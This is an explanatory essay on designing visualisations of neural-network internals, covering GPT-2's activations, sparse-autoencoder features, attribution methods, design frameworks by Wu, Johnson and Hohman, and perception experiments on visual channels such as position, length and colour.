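# How to choose a visualisation of a neural network's internals

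## What there is to see inside a network, and the choices behind a picture of it

A visualisation of a neural network's internals is a picture in which marks, such as dots, bars or coloured words, stand for numbers that the network stores or computes. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units in layers, and training shapes its behaviour by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. A person would learn little from reading a list of those strengths, so researchers draw pictures, usually to find out why a network gave a certain answer or what it has learned in general. Teachers draw them to show students how neural networks work.

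Any such picture leaves out most of the network. The easiest way to see how much is to follow one short phrase through a network and count.

### One phrase through a transformer

The transformer is the type of network behind ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching tool that runs a transformer, GPT-2, in the reader's web browser. It illustrates the transformer's first step with the phrase "Data visualization empowers". OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards. The researchers chose it because it is well known, fast and similar in architecture to its much larger successors. The sizes below are for its smallest version, GPT-2 small.

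A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens are "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers", so a picture that colours tokens will colour the two halves of "empowers" separately. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens, and the network receives four whole numbers, each the index of a token in that vocabulary. A lookup table turns each index into a list of 768 numbers, the token's embedding, and the network adds a second list that marks the token's position.

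The four lists then pass through 12 blocks, one after another. Each block changes them in two steps.

The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. The block computes three shorter lists from each token's list, called the query, the key and the value. To calculate how much "powers" should take from "Data", the block multiplies the query of "powers" by the key of "Data", entry by entry, and adds up the products. It does the same for the other tokens, scales the scores, and converts them into shares that add up to 1, called attention weights. "powers" then receives the values of all four tokens mixed in those proportions. Causal masking sets the share of every later token to zero, so "Data" can draw only on itself. Each block runs 12 copies of this calculation in parallel, called attention heads, each with different queries, keys and values. The model has 12 blocks, so it has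 144 heads. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*, a page on a public site for browsing the insides of models, lets a visitor pick one head by layer and number, or rank the heads by some measure and look at the top eight.

The second step processes each token separately. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, pushes most of the negative ones close to zero, and reduces the result back to 768. The 3,072 units in the middle are the block's neurons. An activation is the number a unit inside the network produces for a given input, so the term covers both the values of these neurons and the lists of 768 numbers passed from block to block.

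After the last block, the network turns each token's final list into 50,257 output probabilities, one for every token that might come next. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before a program picks a token, so a bar chart of the same prediction changes shape with the temperature.

All the quantities so far depend on the phrase. The weights do not. They are the numbers that training fixed, the ones by which the network multiplies the lists at every step, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them. (Attention weights, in spite of the name, are not weights in this sense, since the network computes them afresh for each text.)

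Researchers also draw two things that they must first compute with extra machinery. One of these is the feature. A list of 768 activations is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that appears to stand for one concept. To find such directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two formulas:

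*f*(*x*) = σ(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f*(*x*) + *b*_dec

Here *x* is the list of activations and *f*(*x*) is a much longer list. Each column of the matrix *W*_dec is one direction, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* by adding up those directions in the amounts given by *f*(*x*). The *b* terms are constants, which training also sets. The function σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both the squared error between *x* and *x̂* and the number of non-zero entries in *f*(*x*), so a few of the many available directions account for most of each list of activations. For Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders with between about 16,000 and a million directions, and aimed for only 10 to 150 of them to be active on a token. This is useful for visualisation because it can replace an unreadable list of 768 raw activations with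 a readable list of 50 active features.

McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model supposedly represents, because training doesn't guarantee that the two coincide. Most tools use "feature" for both. Joseph Bloom (jbloom in *GPT2 Small SAEs*) released twelve sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, one for the input of each block, each with 32 times as many directions as activations. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* lists 24,576 directions for the first.

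Attribution, a score for how much an input or some internal part contributed to an output, also takes extra computing. *Model Visualization*, Sherry Tongshuang Wu's slides for a guest lecture in Stanford's course CS 329X, explains two simple ways to get one score per token. The gradient method calculates how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each token's embedding. LIME feeds the network many variants of the text and records the predictions. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, with the variants closest to the original counting most, and uses the coefficients as the scores. In Wu's example, a lukewarm film review, the predictions for the variants run from 98.7 per cent negative to 74.5 per cent positive. Wu also lists self-attention as a way to compute attribution, but this is more doubtful, because an attention weight records how much a head took from a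 token without showing how that affected the output.

For the four tokens of the example, the arrays come to this:

| What one could draw | Shape in GPT-2 small | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 4 |
| Activations before, between and after the blocks | 13 × 4 × 768 | 39,936 |
| Activations of MLP neurons | 12 × 4 × 3,072 | 147,456 |
| Attention weights | 12 × 12 × 4 × 4 | 2,304 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 12 × 4 × 24,576 | 1,179,648 (mostly zero) |
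| Attribution of one output to the tokens | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution from one layer's features to the next layer's, at one token | 24,576 × 24,576 | 603,979,776 |
| Outputs | 4 × 50,257 | 201,028 |
| Weights | many matrices | about 124 million |

A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels. Several rows of the table would fit on one, and the four attribution scores would fit in a line of print, but only because the phrase is so short. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length, reaching about 151 million at GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. The model's learned weights, at one pixel each, would fill fifteen screens regardless of the text, and a viewer would see only coloured noise.

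Current models are much larger. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, has 61 layers, lists of 7,168 numbers compared with GPT-2's 768, and 128 heads per layer, or 7,808 in all. Its 1.6 trillion weights would need about 193,000 screens. Only about 3 per cent of them are used for any one token, so anyone drawing the weights must also decide whether to include the idle ones. A line in an attention diagram, which ends at a single token in GPT-2, would often end at a block of text in this model, because each head handles only the latest 128 tokens individually. Older text is compressed into one entry for every 4 or every 128 tokens, depending on the layer.

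### Four lists of choices

Somebody therefore has to choose what to show and how. Wu's lecture offers a compact framework for doing so. The slides carry no date, but Nieto (2023), in *Interactive Visualization*, the student notes on the lecture, puts it on 19 April 2023, and the course schedule from Stanford agrees. Wu treats a visualisation as a thing with "parameters" that its maker sets, and sorts the options into four lists:

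- Goal, or why to visualise: local understanding, global understanding, communication, education.
- Content, or what to visualise: input distribution, the mapping from inputs to outputs, activations, attention, post-hoc explanations, architecture, parameter spaces.
- Encoding, or how to visualise: line chart, bar chart, scatter plot, graph, saliency map.
- Context, or what helps the picture communicate: annotations, text integration, aggregation, dimension reduction, small multiples.

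Local understanding means knowing why the network did what it did on one input, and global understanding means knowing what it does across a range of inputs. Another of Wu's slides lists a fifth goal, debugging, which is missing from the figure with the four lists. Post-hoc explanations (written "postdoc" in the slides, evidently a slip) are computed after the network has run, like the attributions above. A parameter space shows how behaviour changes as several settings vary together. A saliency map colours the parts of an input by their importance.

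In the context list, an annotation is a word or mark added to a picture to identify something in it. Text integration connects the surrounding prose to the picture, for example by giving a term the same colour in both. Aggregation replaces many values with a summary such as a mean, a maximum or a count. Dimension reduction maps points with many coordinates to two or three dimensions. Small multiples are small charts that share scales so readers can compare them. Wu also recommends linked views, although they appear in none of the four lists. These are charts in which selecting something in one changes the others.

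The framework is mainly useful for separating decisions that people tend to make together. Suppose the goal is to understand one prediction about "Data visualization empowers", and the content is one attribution score per token. The maker can shade the four tokens or draw four bars without changing the scores. If the maker keeps the shading but replaces the gradient method with LIME, the picture looks much the same but means something different. Wu devotes a slide to each case. A reader who sees only the shaded phrase cannot tell which computation produced it, so a caption that names the method is part of the evidence.

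Two of the lists have an evident forerunner in *Towards a pattern language for visualizing AI*, a written catalogue that accompanies a keynote of the same title by Ian Johnson of the company Observable. The programme of VISxAI (2022), a workshop on explaining AI with visualisations, dates the keynote to 17 October 2022. In design, a pattern language is a catalogue of recurring solutions. Johnson's has four headings: content, context, choice and environment. The entries under context are annotation, text integration, aggregation, dimensionality reduction and small multiples, the same five as in Wu's list and in the same order, followed by "slow build", which Wu leaves out. The entries under content include architecture, activations, attention and parameter spaces, which all appear in Wu's list too.

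The wording also overlaps. Both texts recommend annotations for "pointing out examples of patterns and important elements", and both describe text integration as thoughtful layout and consistent use of colour. Wu's slides give no credit beside the four lists. Borrowing from Johnson is the most likely explanation, since the keynote came six months before the lecture, but the catalogue is undated and neither text describes the connection. Nieto's notes make the source harder to trace, because their passage on parameter spaces is nearly Johnson's word for word but credits another writer, Jay Alammar.

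Johnson's heading "choice" covers what an interactive picture lets its reader do, such as control the playback of an animation or type in an input, and he files linked views there. Wu's four lists have no such heading, though Wu discusses interaction at length in the lecture. Wu also softens the advice on aggregation. Johnson's rule is "Aggregate sparingly", because a summary hides the actual data behind a computation nobody can see, and he wants each summary to link back to its data points. Wu calls some aggregation important. With arrays of the size above, Wu is surely right that some is unavoidable, and Johnson's link back to the data is the obvious safeguard.

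*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field using an older and broader scheme than Wu's, with six headings: why, who, what, how, when and where. Why, what and how correspond roughly to goal, content and encoding, while Wu's lists omit "who" and "when". "Who" separates the developers who build networks, the users who apply existing ones with less expertise, and people with no background in the subject. "When" separates pictures that people watch during training, to see whether the network is learning at all, from pictures of a finished network. A developer halfway through a training run mostly needs a line chart of the error, which would be useless to somebody asking why the finished model gave one odd answer. "Where" covers fields of application and the research community, and helps less with the design of any single picture.

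Hohman and colleagues also draw the boundaries differently from Wu. They count aggregated information as something to show, under "what", and dimensionality reduction as a way of showing things, under "how". Wu puts both under context, as aids to communication. The survey's classification seems sounder, because averaging changes which quantity is shown and dimensionality reduction decides where every point goes. Someone who treats either as a finishing touch may overlook how much it affects what the picture shows.

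The content list also omits the features of sparse autoencoders and the network's weights. Johnson includes weights, as do Hohman and colleagues. The omission of features is understandable, because the list comes from a lecture given in April 2023, and the earliest work on sparse autoencoders in language models that McDougall and colleagues cite dates from the same year. Features have since become common. In November 2026, six of the eight collections that Neuronpedia offered for GPT-2 small were sets of features.

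The larger omission is a rule for using a choice from one list to make a choice from the next. Four goals, seven kinds of content and five encodings allow 140 combinations, and using or not using each of the five context options raises that to 4,480. Most of these make no sense, but a reader can't tell which from the lists alone. Wu says in passing that bars suit exact numbers, colour suits a rough sense of relative importance, and a line chart suits a trend over time. Wu also reproduces a ranking of visual channels (properties such as position, length and colour that can carry a value) and insists that a picture should fit its communication goal. But the lecture gives no rule for choosing between, say, attention weights and attributions once the goal is to understand a single prediction.

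## Deciding what the picture is for

The goal to "see what the model is doing" is too vague to guide what to show or how to encode it. A more useful goal is to answer a question about a particular behaviour on stated inputs, with at least two possible answers that would look different in the picture. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) also starts from purpose, with intent as the first of its four headings, followed by object, presentation and methodology.

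Getting to such a question is harder than it sounds. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students explored the language model Llama-3.1-8B with logit lens. This technique applies the transformer's last step, which produces token probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers too, giving a provisional next token for every layer. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the intermediate layers, and typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to get from this result to "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior".

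The result is relevant to several questions but doesn't settle any of them. One is whether "steward" had any effect on the answer "co" for this prompt. Logit lens is the wrong tool for that question because it shows what is present in a layer, not what later layers use. Someone would have to change the activation and watch the output. Another question is whether the model gives women lower-ranked jobs. Testing that would take many occupations, chosen before anyone looks at the results, and the same prompts with the sexes reversed. A developer might instead suspect that the odd answer comes from the prompt's format, and would try other formats.

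### The five goals, and when a picture has met them

Wu defines each of the five goals in one line, by what the maker of the picture wants. It is easier to check a picture against what its reader should be able to do after seeing it.

Wu's example of a question about local understanding is which token mattered for a prediction. A developer puzzled by one output might ask this, and so might someone whose application a model rejected. After seeing the picture, the reader should be able to name a change to the input or to an internal value that does change the output when someone tries it. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user then copies in a single activation, at layer 20, from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a technique called activation patching, and the answer changes to "Paris".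 This shows that the copied activation was enough to change this answer, but not that the model holds the location only there or that layer 20 matters for other landmarks.

Global understanding starts with questions such as "What does this network respond to when it labels a photograph as a tench?" Researchers and anyone deciding whether to trust a network with new data ask such questions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose a demanding test, which is whether the reader can predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to make the picture.

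Naming what a unit detects is a weaker achievement. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method for feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly excites a chosen unit. One task in its 58-person study was to describe a generated image in a word or short phrase. Descriptions of VITAL's images came much closer to the correct class than descriptions of images from rival methods. This is good evidence that image quality matters, but a person can describe an image correctly and still not know when the unit will affect a prediction.

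Developers do most of the debugging, and a typical question is "Which of our training examples have the wrong label?" Wu shows a chart that suits this question, called a data map. After every pass through the training data, the developer records the probability that the network gives to each example's label. The chart plots each example by the mean of these probabilities on one axis and their standard deviation on the other. Examples with a low mean and a low deviation, which the network gets wrong throughout training, often turn out to have wrong labels. A picture succeeds at debugging when it helps the developer find something to correct and the correction removes the error. An accurate picture that leads to no correction has failed at debugging, though it may be good for global understanding.

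People make a picture for communication when they already have a finding that somebody else needs to know. A manager may ask how often a network makes a certain mistake, or a reviewer how well the evidence supports a paper's claim. After seeing the picture, the reader should be able to restate the claim, including the inputs it covers. Visual form makes a difference. Wu quotes a 2021 experiment by Henrik Mucha and colleagues that found significant differences between ways of drawing the same LIME explanation. But the choice of subject probably matters more. Huang, Yeh and colleagues write in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) that people who use AI for everyday purposes generally want to know how confident a model is and what context it draws on. They care less about its internals, so even a careful diagram of attention heads wouldn't tell them what they want to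 know.

Education covers general audiences and students. A teacher might want a class to see why "Data", in the phrase "Data visualization empowers", can draw only on itself. Students who understand this can answer the same question about a new sentence without the picture. Many evaluations test something easier. *NeuroViz* (2026) describes a tool that animates training, and the aims of its user study include measuring usability, perceived workload and perceived trust. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) relies on subjective ratings. Ratings are a poor substitute for questions with right answers. Some of the philosophy students, for example, left the workshop less confident that they understood language models, although Lincroft and colleagues judged their observations competent.

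Wu's list leaves out comparison, which the survey by Hohman and colleagues includes under "comparing and selecting models". To compare models, researchers must also decide what counts as the same. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They then looked for circuits, small sets of components that preserve a behaviour when the researcher switches off the rest. In one comparison, they used an ordinary network and one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. When they compared groups of connections, the two networks' circuits had little in common, sometimes hardly more than would be expected by chance. When they compared lists of the top attention heads, the overlap was much higher, but it fell sharply once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.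 Researchers therefore can't say whether two models use the same circuit until they specify which parts to compare and how to choose them.

### Cutting up the activations of one image

Wu's lecture lacks a rule for choosing content, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) supplies part of one. Its main example is a photograph of a Labrador retriever run through GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

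At each layer, GoogLeNet applies the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. The activations form a cube whose sides are the image's height, its width, and the list of channels. Grouping them by position shows where in the photograph the evidence for "Labrador retriever" lies, but not which detectors there mattered. Grouping them by channel shows that a floppy-ear detector contributed, without showing where it fired. Showing every combination of position and channel keeps all of this information, but leaves the reader with tens of thousands of neurons.

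Olah and colleagues prefer to form groups. They flatten the cube into a matrix *A*, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and look for two much smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product comes close to it:

*A* ≈ *W H*

Each row of *H* describes a group of channels that tend to fire together, and the matching column of *W* shows where in the photograph that group is active. A small set of groups can then represent the whole layer. However, the groups fit only one photograph and must be recalculated for the next. A colour that marks ears in one picture may therefore mark grass in another, so colour is not a valid way to compare the two.

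What goes into the matrix depends on what the picture is for. The maker factorises the activations to show what the network detected, the gradient to show what would change its behaviour, and the attributions to show what caused the current output. The same applies to text. The student's "steward" came from activations, so it could show only what was present. Answering Wu's question about which token mattered requires attributions rather than attention weights.

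The rule is logically sound, but it has the weaknesses of the methods it relies on. Olah and colleagues estimate a neuron's attribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient. They acknowledge research that found many attribution techniques unreliable, and they call their own interfaces speculative.

### From one input to all inputs

Claims about a network range from local to global. A claim can cover one input, one class, one dataset or every input the network might receive, and each broader claim needs its own evidence.

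In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built a tool for visualising how a network responds to a whole class of images rather than one image. They applied it to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and to ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, Summit takes the highest value in every channel, ignoring where it occurred. It ranks the channels by these values and keeps the strongest until they make up 3 per cent of the total. A channel's score for a class is the number of photographs in that class for which it was kept. Summit uses similar counts to find the five channels in the previous layer that most often have the greatest influence on each channel. A ranking algorithm then selects the most important part of the resulting network of channels, and the tool draws it as a graph in which larger images stand for higher counts.

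The graph for tench, a yellow-brown fish, contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people. The first fish detectors appeared only in a middle layer, and they responded to the body and scales, not to eyes or fins. Hohman, Park and colleagues checked the photographs and found that most of them show a person holding up a catch. For comparison they chose the lionfish, which people seldom hold because its spines are venomous, and found no people detectors in its graph. This is a good argument for working at the level of a class, since a hand in one photograph could be an accident, but a network can learn to rely on hands that appear in most of a class's photographs.

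Counts show which detectors fire, but someone would have to remove the hands from the photographs to find out how much InceptionV1's prediction depends on them. Counts also don't show which channels rank highly together. If two channels in a layer each rank highly in half of the photographs, the reader can't tell whether it is the same half. The evidence for Summit consists of explorations like this one by the people who built it. They had shown it to other researchers but had not yet run the long-term studies they planned.

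A picture that summarises a dataset may also depend on which examples the dataset happens to contain. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much single connections in GPT-2 small affect the output on different prompts for the same task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. They then drew 100 new versions of each dataset from the original examples, allowing repeats, and extracted a circuit from each version. The average overlap between two circuits, meaning the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either, was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. With that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8, over at least 100 redraws, before calling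 a circuit stable. A diagram of a single circuit doesn't show this variation, so the average overlap belongs in the caption.

Even a description that fits a whole dataset may fail outside it. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings where the rules disagree, such as "))((", some networks followed the first rule and some the second. A few followed neither and judged by the first bracket alone, which they did not do on familiar strings.

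Li and colleagues could often predict the nesting rule from attention patterns observed only on familiar strings. When they switched off some of the attention heads behind these predictions, they found that those heads had been working against the rule. A picture can therefore be good evidence of what a network will do but poor evidence of how it does it, so its maker has to decide which of the two they want to know.

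The bracket networks also show why a finding about one network may not hold for another. Among those with two or three layers, the training settings and random starting values influenced which rule a network learned. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises this problem for language models in general: researchers study particular models and find it hard to define the population their claims should apply to.

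### How many cases support a general claim

Suppose a developer believes that a certain channel responds to hands, draws 20 photographs at random from all those in which the channel is strongly active, and finds hands in every one. If a share *p* of such photographs were exceptions, the chance of missing them in 20 independent draws would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. The largest share still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

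(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Up to about 14 per cent of the photographs could therefore still be exceptions. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the general formula, 1 − α^(1/*n*), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The developer would need 59 photographs without an exception to lower the limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent. A single exception among 20 raises the limit to about 22 per cent.

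The calculation holds only if the developer chose the description before the draw, since anyone can find a description that fits 20 photographs after looking at them. The calculation also assumes a random draw, which many tools don't provide. When a user points at a channel in Summit, for example, the tool displays the ten image patches in the dataset that excite the channel most. Such patches are useful for guessing what a channel detects, but they can't be used to limit how many exceptions there might be. If a tool picks the 20 photographs that fit best, all the others could be exceptions.

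### Matching the other choices to the goal

The table gives a starting point for each goal. In the last column, "experiments" means researchers have tested the choice or something close to it, and "practice" means the choice rests on advice and worked examples.

| Goal | Content | Encoding | Aggregation | Annotation | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local understanding | Attributions, checked by changing an input or an activation | Shaded text for a rough ranking, bars for exact scores | None across inputs | The attribution method | An average over other inputs can hide the cause in this one | Practice: Wu; Olah and colleagues |
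| Global understanding | Activations, features or attention over a random sample, beside the outputs | Scatter plot or graph | Counts over a stated set, with links to single cases | The set, its size, its stability and some exceptions | A pattern may not hold outside the set behind it | Experiments for content and aggregation: Li and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues. Practice for the rest |
| Debugging | Errors, and the network's record on each training example | Scatter plot, or a line chart for change during training | Over time only, so that each dot remains one example | Names of the suspect examples | The developer has to reach the case that needs correcting | Practice: Wu |
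| Communication | The one quantity that supports the claim | Bars for exact values, a line for a trend | As much as the claim allows, with the spread | A typical case and an exception | The reader has not seen the data | Practice: Wu |
| Education | Architecture, with activations for a short text that the learner can change | Flow diagram | Detail hidden until the learner asks for it | Plain words beside each part | Learners have to connect a number with the part that produced it | Experiments on whole tools, with mixed results: Lincroft and colleagues. Practice for the separate choices |

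No row is based entirely on experiments. The row for global understanding has the best support, but its two experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and neither tested whether people read the pictures correctly. The preference for a flow diagram in the education row comes from the workshop, where ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps and several of them asked for a more direct, token-by-token view. Lincroft and colleagues later compared their own tool with Transformer Explainer in a test of 61 people, but the results were inconclusive about which taught more.

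### What practitioners say they lack

There is little evidence on what researchers want from such pictures. Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, reports on a survey and interviews with people who work on interpretability, and concludes that their tools don't work together, that this disrupts their workflow, and that they have too little support for tracing a decision to particular neurons. The only chart from the survey shows two responses, and Davis describes only one interview, with the Harvard doctoral researcher Shivam Raval. Raval valued interactive pictures for forming and checking hypotheses, and worried that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools.

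Evidence from at most three people can suggest a problem but can't show that it is common. Davis's claim that no tool combines attributions with activations in one workflow is too strong, because Olah and colleagues had combined them in 2018, though only in demonstrations on an image classifier. Davis's remedy is a prototype with flow diagrams, treemaps and density plots, but it had not yet gone through usability testing.

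Several of the philosophy students asked instead for a way to change an activation and see whether the model used it, and one had produced too many graphs to read. Their requests fit a gap that Huang and colleagues found when they sorted 11 existing interfaces by purpose and audience. Eight serve experts. The three for lay users show what a model has inferred about the user or which traits its replies are likely to display, and only one lets the user change anything inside the model.

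## Choosing position, length or colour for the numbers

Wu recommends colour for a rough idea of importance and bars for exact values. This advice is based on a 1980s ranking of visual channels. The experiments behind the ranking used bar charts and pie charts, and colour's low rank came from an argument rather than an experiment. Researchers have since compared coloured words with bars, and their results support part of the advice.

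### Nominal, ordered and quantitative data

The right channel depends first on the kind of data. Wu distinguishes the kinds by the operations that make sense on them. With nominal data, such as types of fruit, one can only ask whether two items are the same. An attention head's identity is nominal, even though programs number the heads. Ordered data, such as grades of meat or a list of words from most to least important, also have a ranking. Quantitative data allow at least some arithmetic. One can subtract one date from another, but calling one value twice another makes sense only if the scale has a true zero, which lengths have and dates do not.

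Attention weights, probabilities and attribution scores have a true zero, but logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into output probabilities, do not. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits mean anything. If someone draws logits of 1 and 3 as bars, the second bar is three times as long as the first. Adding 1 to both logits makes it only twice as long, though the prediction is the same. Dots on an axis show the difference without suggesting a ratio.

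*Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986) describes a program that used this kind of reasoning to design charts. The program accepted only designs that expressed all the facts in the data and nothing else. In Mackinlay's example of a failure, a bar chart uses bar length to show each car's country of origin. Most people would take a longer bar to mean more of something, but countries have no such order. Colouring the 12 attention heads in a GPT-2 layer from light to dark would wrongly suggest an order in the same way.

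Among acceptable designs, the program preferred the one that people should read most accurately. The ranking in Wu's lecture, taken from slides by Jeffrey Heer, follows Mackinlay's and has a separate order for each kind of data. "Density" means how light or dark a mark is.

| Rank | Quantitative | Ordered | Nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position | Position | Position |
| 2 | Length | Density | Colour hue |
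| 3 | Angle | Colour saturation | Texture |
| 4 | Slope | Colour hue | Connection |
| 5 | Area | Texture | Containment |
| 6 | Volume | Connection | Density |
| 7 | Density | Containment | Colour saturation |
| 8 | Colour saturation | Length | Shape |
| 9 | Colour hue | Angle | Length |
| 10 | Texture | Slope | Angle |
| 11 | Connection | Area | Slope |
| 12 | Containment | Volume | Area |
| 13 | Shape | Shape | Volume |

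Position comes first in every column. Across the columns, length drops from second place to eighth and then ninth, while hue rises from ninth to second. Mackinlay explains a similar drop for area. If a reader slightly misjudges the size of a circle that represents a price, they get the price slightly wrong. If the circle represents a day of the week, the same error can make them mistake Monday for Tuesday, so Mackinlay thought area could safely show only about three ordered values.

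The columns also explain Wu's advice. A reader who glances at a sentence to see roughly which words mattered is treating the scores as ordered data, for which density and saturation rank far above length. If the reader wants the scores themselves, the data are quantitative and length ranks above both. Words in running text already use position to show reading order, so the maker has to show the scores with a lower-ranked channel or move them off the text into a chart.

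### The experiments behind the ranking

Mackinlay based the columns for ordered and nominal data on existing findings about perception and some analysis, and wrote that the extended ranking "has not been empirically verified". The top of the quantitative column has firmer support. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed an order of accuracy for ten visual judgements and tested part of it. They ranked position along a common scale first and position along separate but identical scales second. Length, direction and angle tied for third, followed by area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation. They left out hue because it has no single obvious order from small to large.

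In one of their experiments, 55 people looked at 50 bar charts on paper. Each chart had dots on two bars or segments, and the participants estimated by eye what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Some pairs shared a baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. Other pairs were segments in stacked bars that started at different heights, which left only their lengths to compare. The true answers ranged from 18 to 83 per cent. Cleveland and McGill discarded four people who hadn't followed the instructions, and measured the rest by

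error = log₂(|judged per cent − true per cent| + 1/8)

where the 1/8 stops a perfect answer from producing the logarithm of zero. Converted back to percentage points, the typical error was roughly 2.5 to 3.5 for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. Cleveland and McGill describe the length errors as 40 to 250 per cent larger, but the upper figure is a slip. Their largest difference, 1.32 on the log scale, is a factor of 2.5, so the error was 150 per cent larger. Length also produced far more bad misses. Errors of more than about 16 points were 5.3 times as frequent as with position.

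The other experiment compared bar charts with pie charts of the same numbers. It had 54 participants, most of whom had also taken part in the bar-chart experiment, and the analysis included 51 of them. The average error for angles in pie charts was almost twice the error for positions in bar charts, and the pie chart did better in only 3 of 40 comparisons.

Wu describes bars as a length encoding, but Cleveland and McGill think people read bars on a common baseline mainly by the position of their ends. When an attribution chart puts bars above the words of a paragraph and the text wraps, each line has its own baseline, so readers can't compare bars on different lines this way. For separated bars, Cleveland and McGill suggest drawing a frame of the same height around each one. Bars of 90 and 95 are hard to tell apart without frames, but in frames of height 100 the gaps above them are 10 and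 5, and it is easy to see that one gap is twice the other.

In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated the bar-chart experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 50 people for each chart, and found the same order. People judged length more accurately than in the original experiment, but still significantly less accurately than position. Heer and Bostock also tested pie charts and circles in the same format so that they could compare them fairly with bars. People judged area less accurately than angle, and both significantly less accurately than position, but they judged angle no less accurately than length. In a further experiment, rectangles were about as hard to judge as circles, and squares were the hardest, perhaps because people compare the sides instead of the areas. Cleveland and McGill's follow-up, *An experiment in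 graphical perception*, again put position first and area last, with length ahead of angle and slope. It also found that accuracy depended on the distance between the two objects being compared.

The experiments therefore support ranking position above length, and both above area, but they don't show where colour belongs. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) knew of no measurements of how well people judge ratios from lightness. Lightness had been ranked low for this task on the basis of expert opinion, which they share.

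### How far the ranking extends

McColeman and colleagues also questioned whether comparing two values is a good model for reading a chart. They showed 49 people a chart for three quarters of a second, then asked them to redraw its values from memory. The charts held two, four or eight values, drawn as bars, a line, grey squares, circles, floating bars or tilted segments. The old ranking of channels did not hold even with two values, and the new ranking changed with the number of values. The number of values affected performance about ten times as much as the channel did.

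This was a test of memory, and readers of attributions can usually keep looking at them, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results for comparing two visible bars. It is more relevant when a reader has to remember the scores for one sentence while studying another on the next page. In that case, showing only the four highest-scoring words out of 20 would probably help more than replacing colour with bars.

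McColeman and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged averages at least as well from shades of colour as from position, which gives Wu's advice some indirect support. In the same body of work, however, position remained best for finding the highest value, which is what a reader does when looking for the most important word in a sentence.

In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues repeated and extended Cleveland and McGill's comparisons, modelled each participant separately, and found that some people's accuracy did not follow the standard order. A ranking based on averages can therefore be wrong for a particular reader, which is a reason to offer the same scores in more than one form. Zeng and Battle (2021) reviewed studies that rank chart designs under ten analysis tasks, and recorded the characteristics of the data alongside the results. Such a record is more useful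 to a chart maker than a single ranking for all purposes.

Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, arguing that researchers should stop running such experiments. Their best evidence concerns colour scales. Guidelines have long advised against rainbow scales, which run through many hues, and recommended scales on which equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. In one experiment, people had to pick the odd one out of four colour-coded maps, and they did best with a rainbow scale and worst with a blue scale that had even steps. A later experiment used the same task and dataset but varied how the odd map differed from the others. People did best with the rainbow scale when the difference was in the overall distribution, and with the blue scale when it was in a small local feature.

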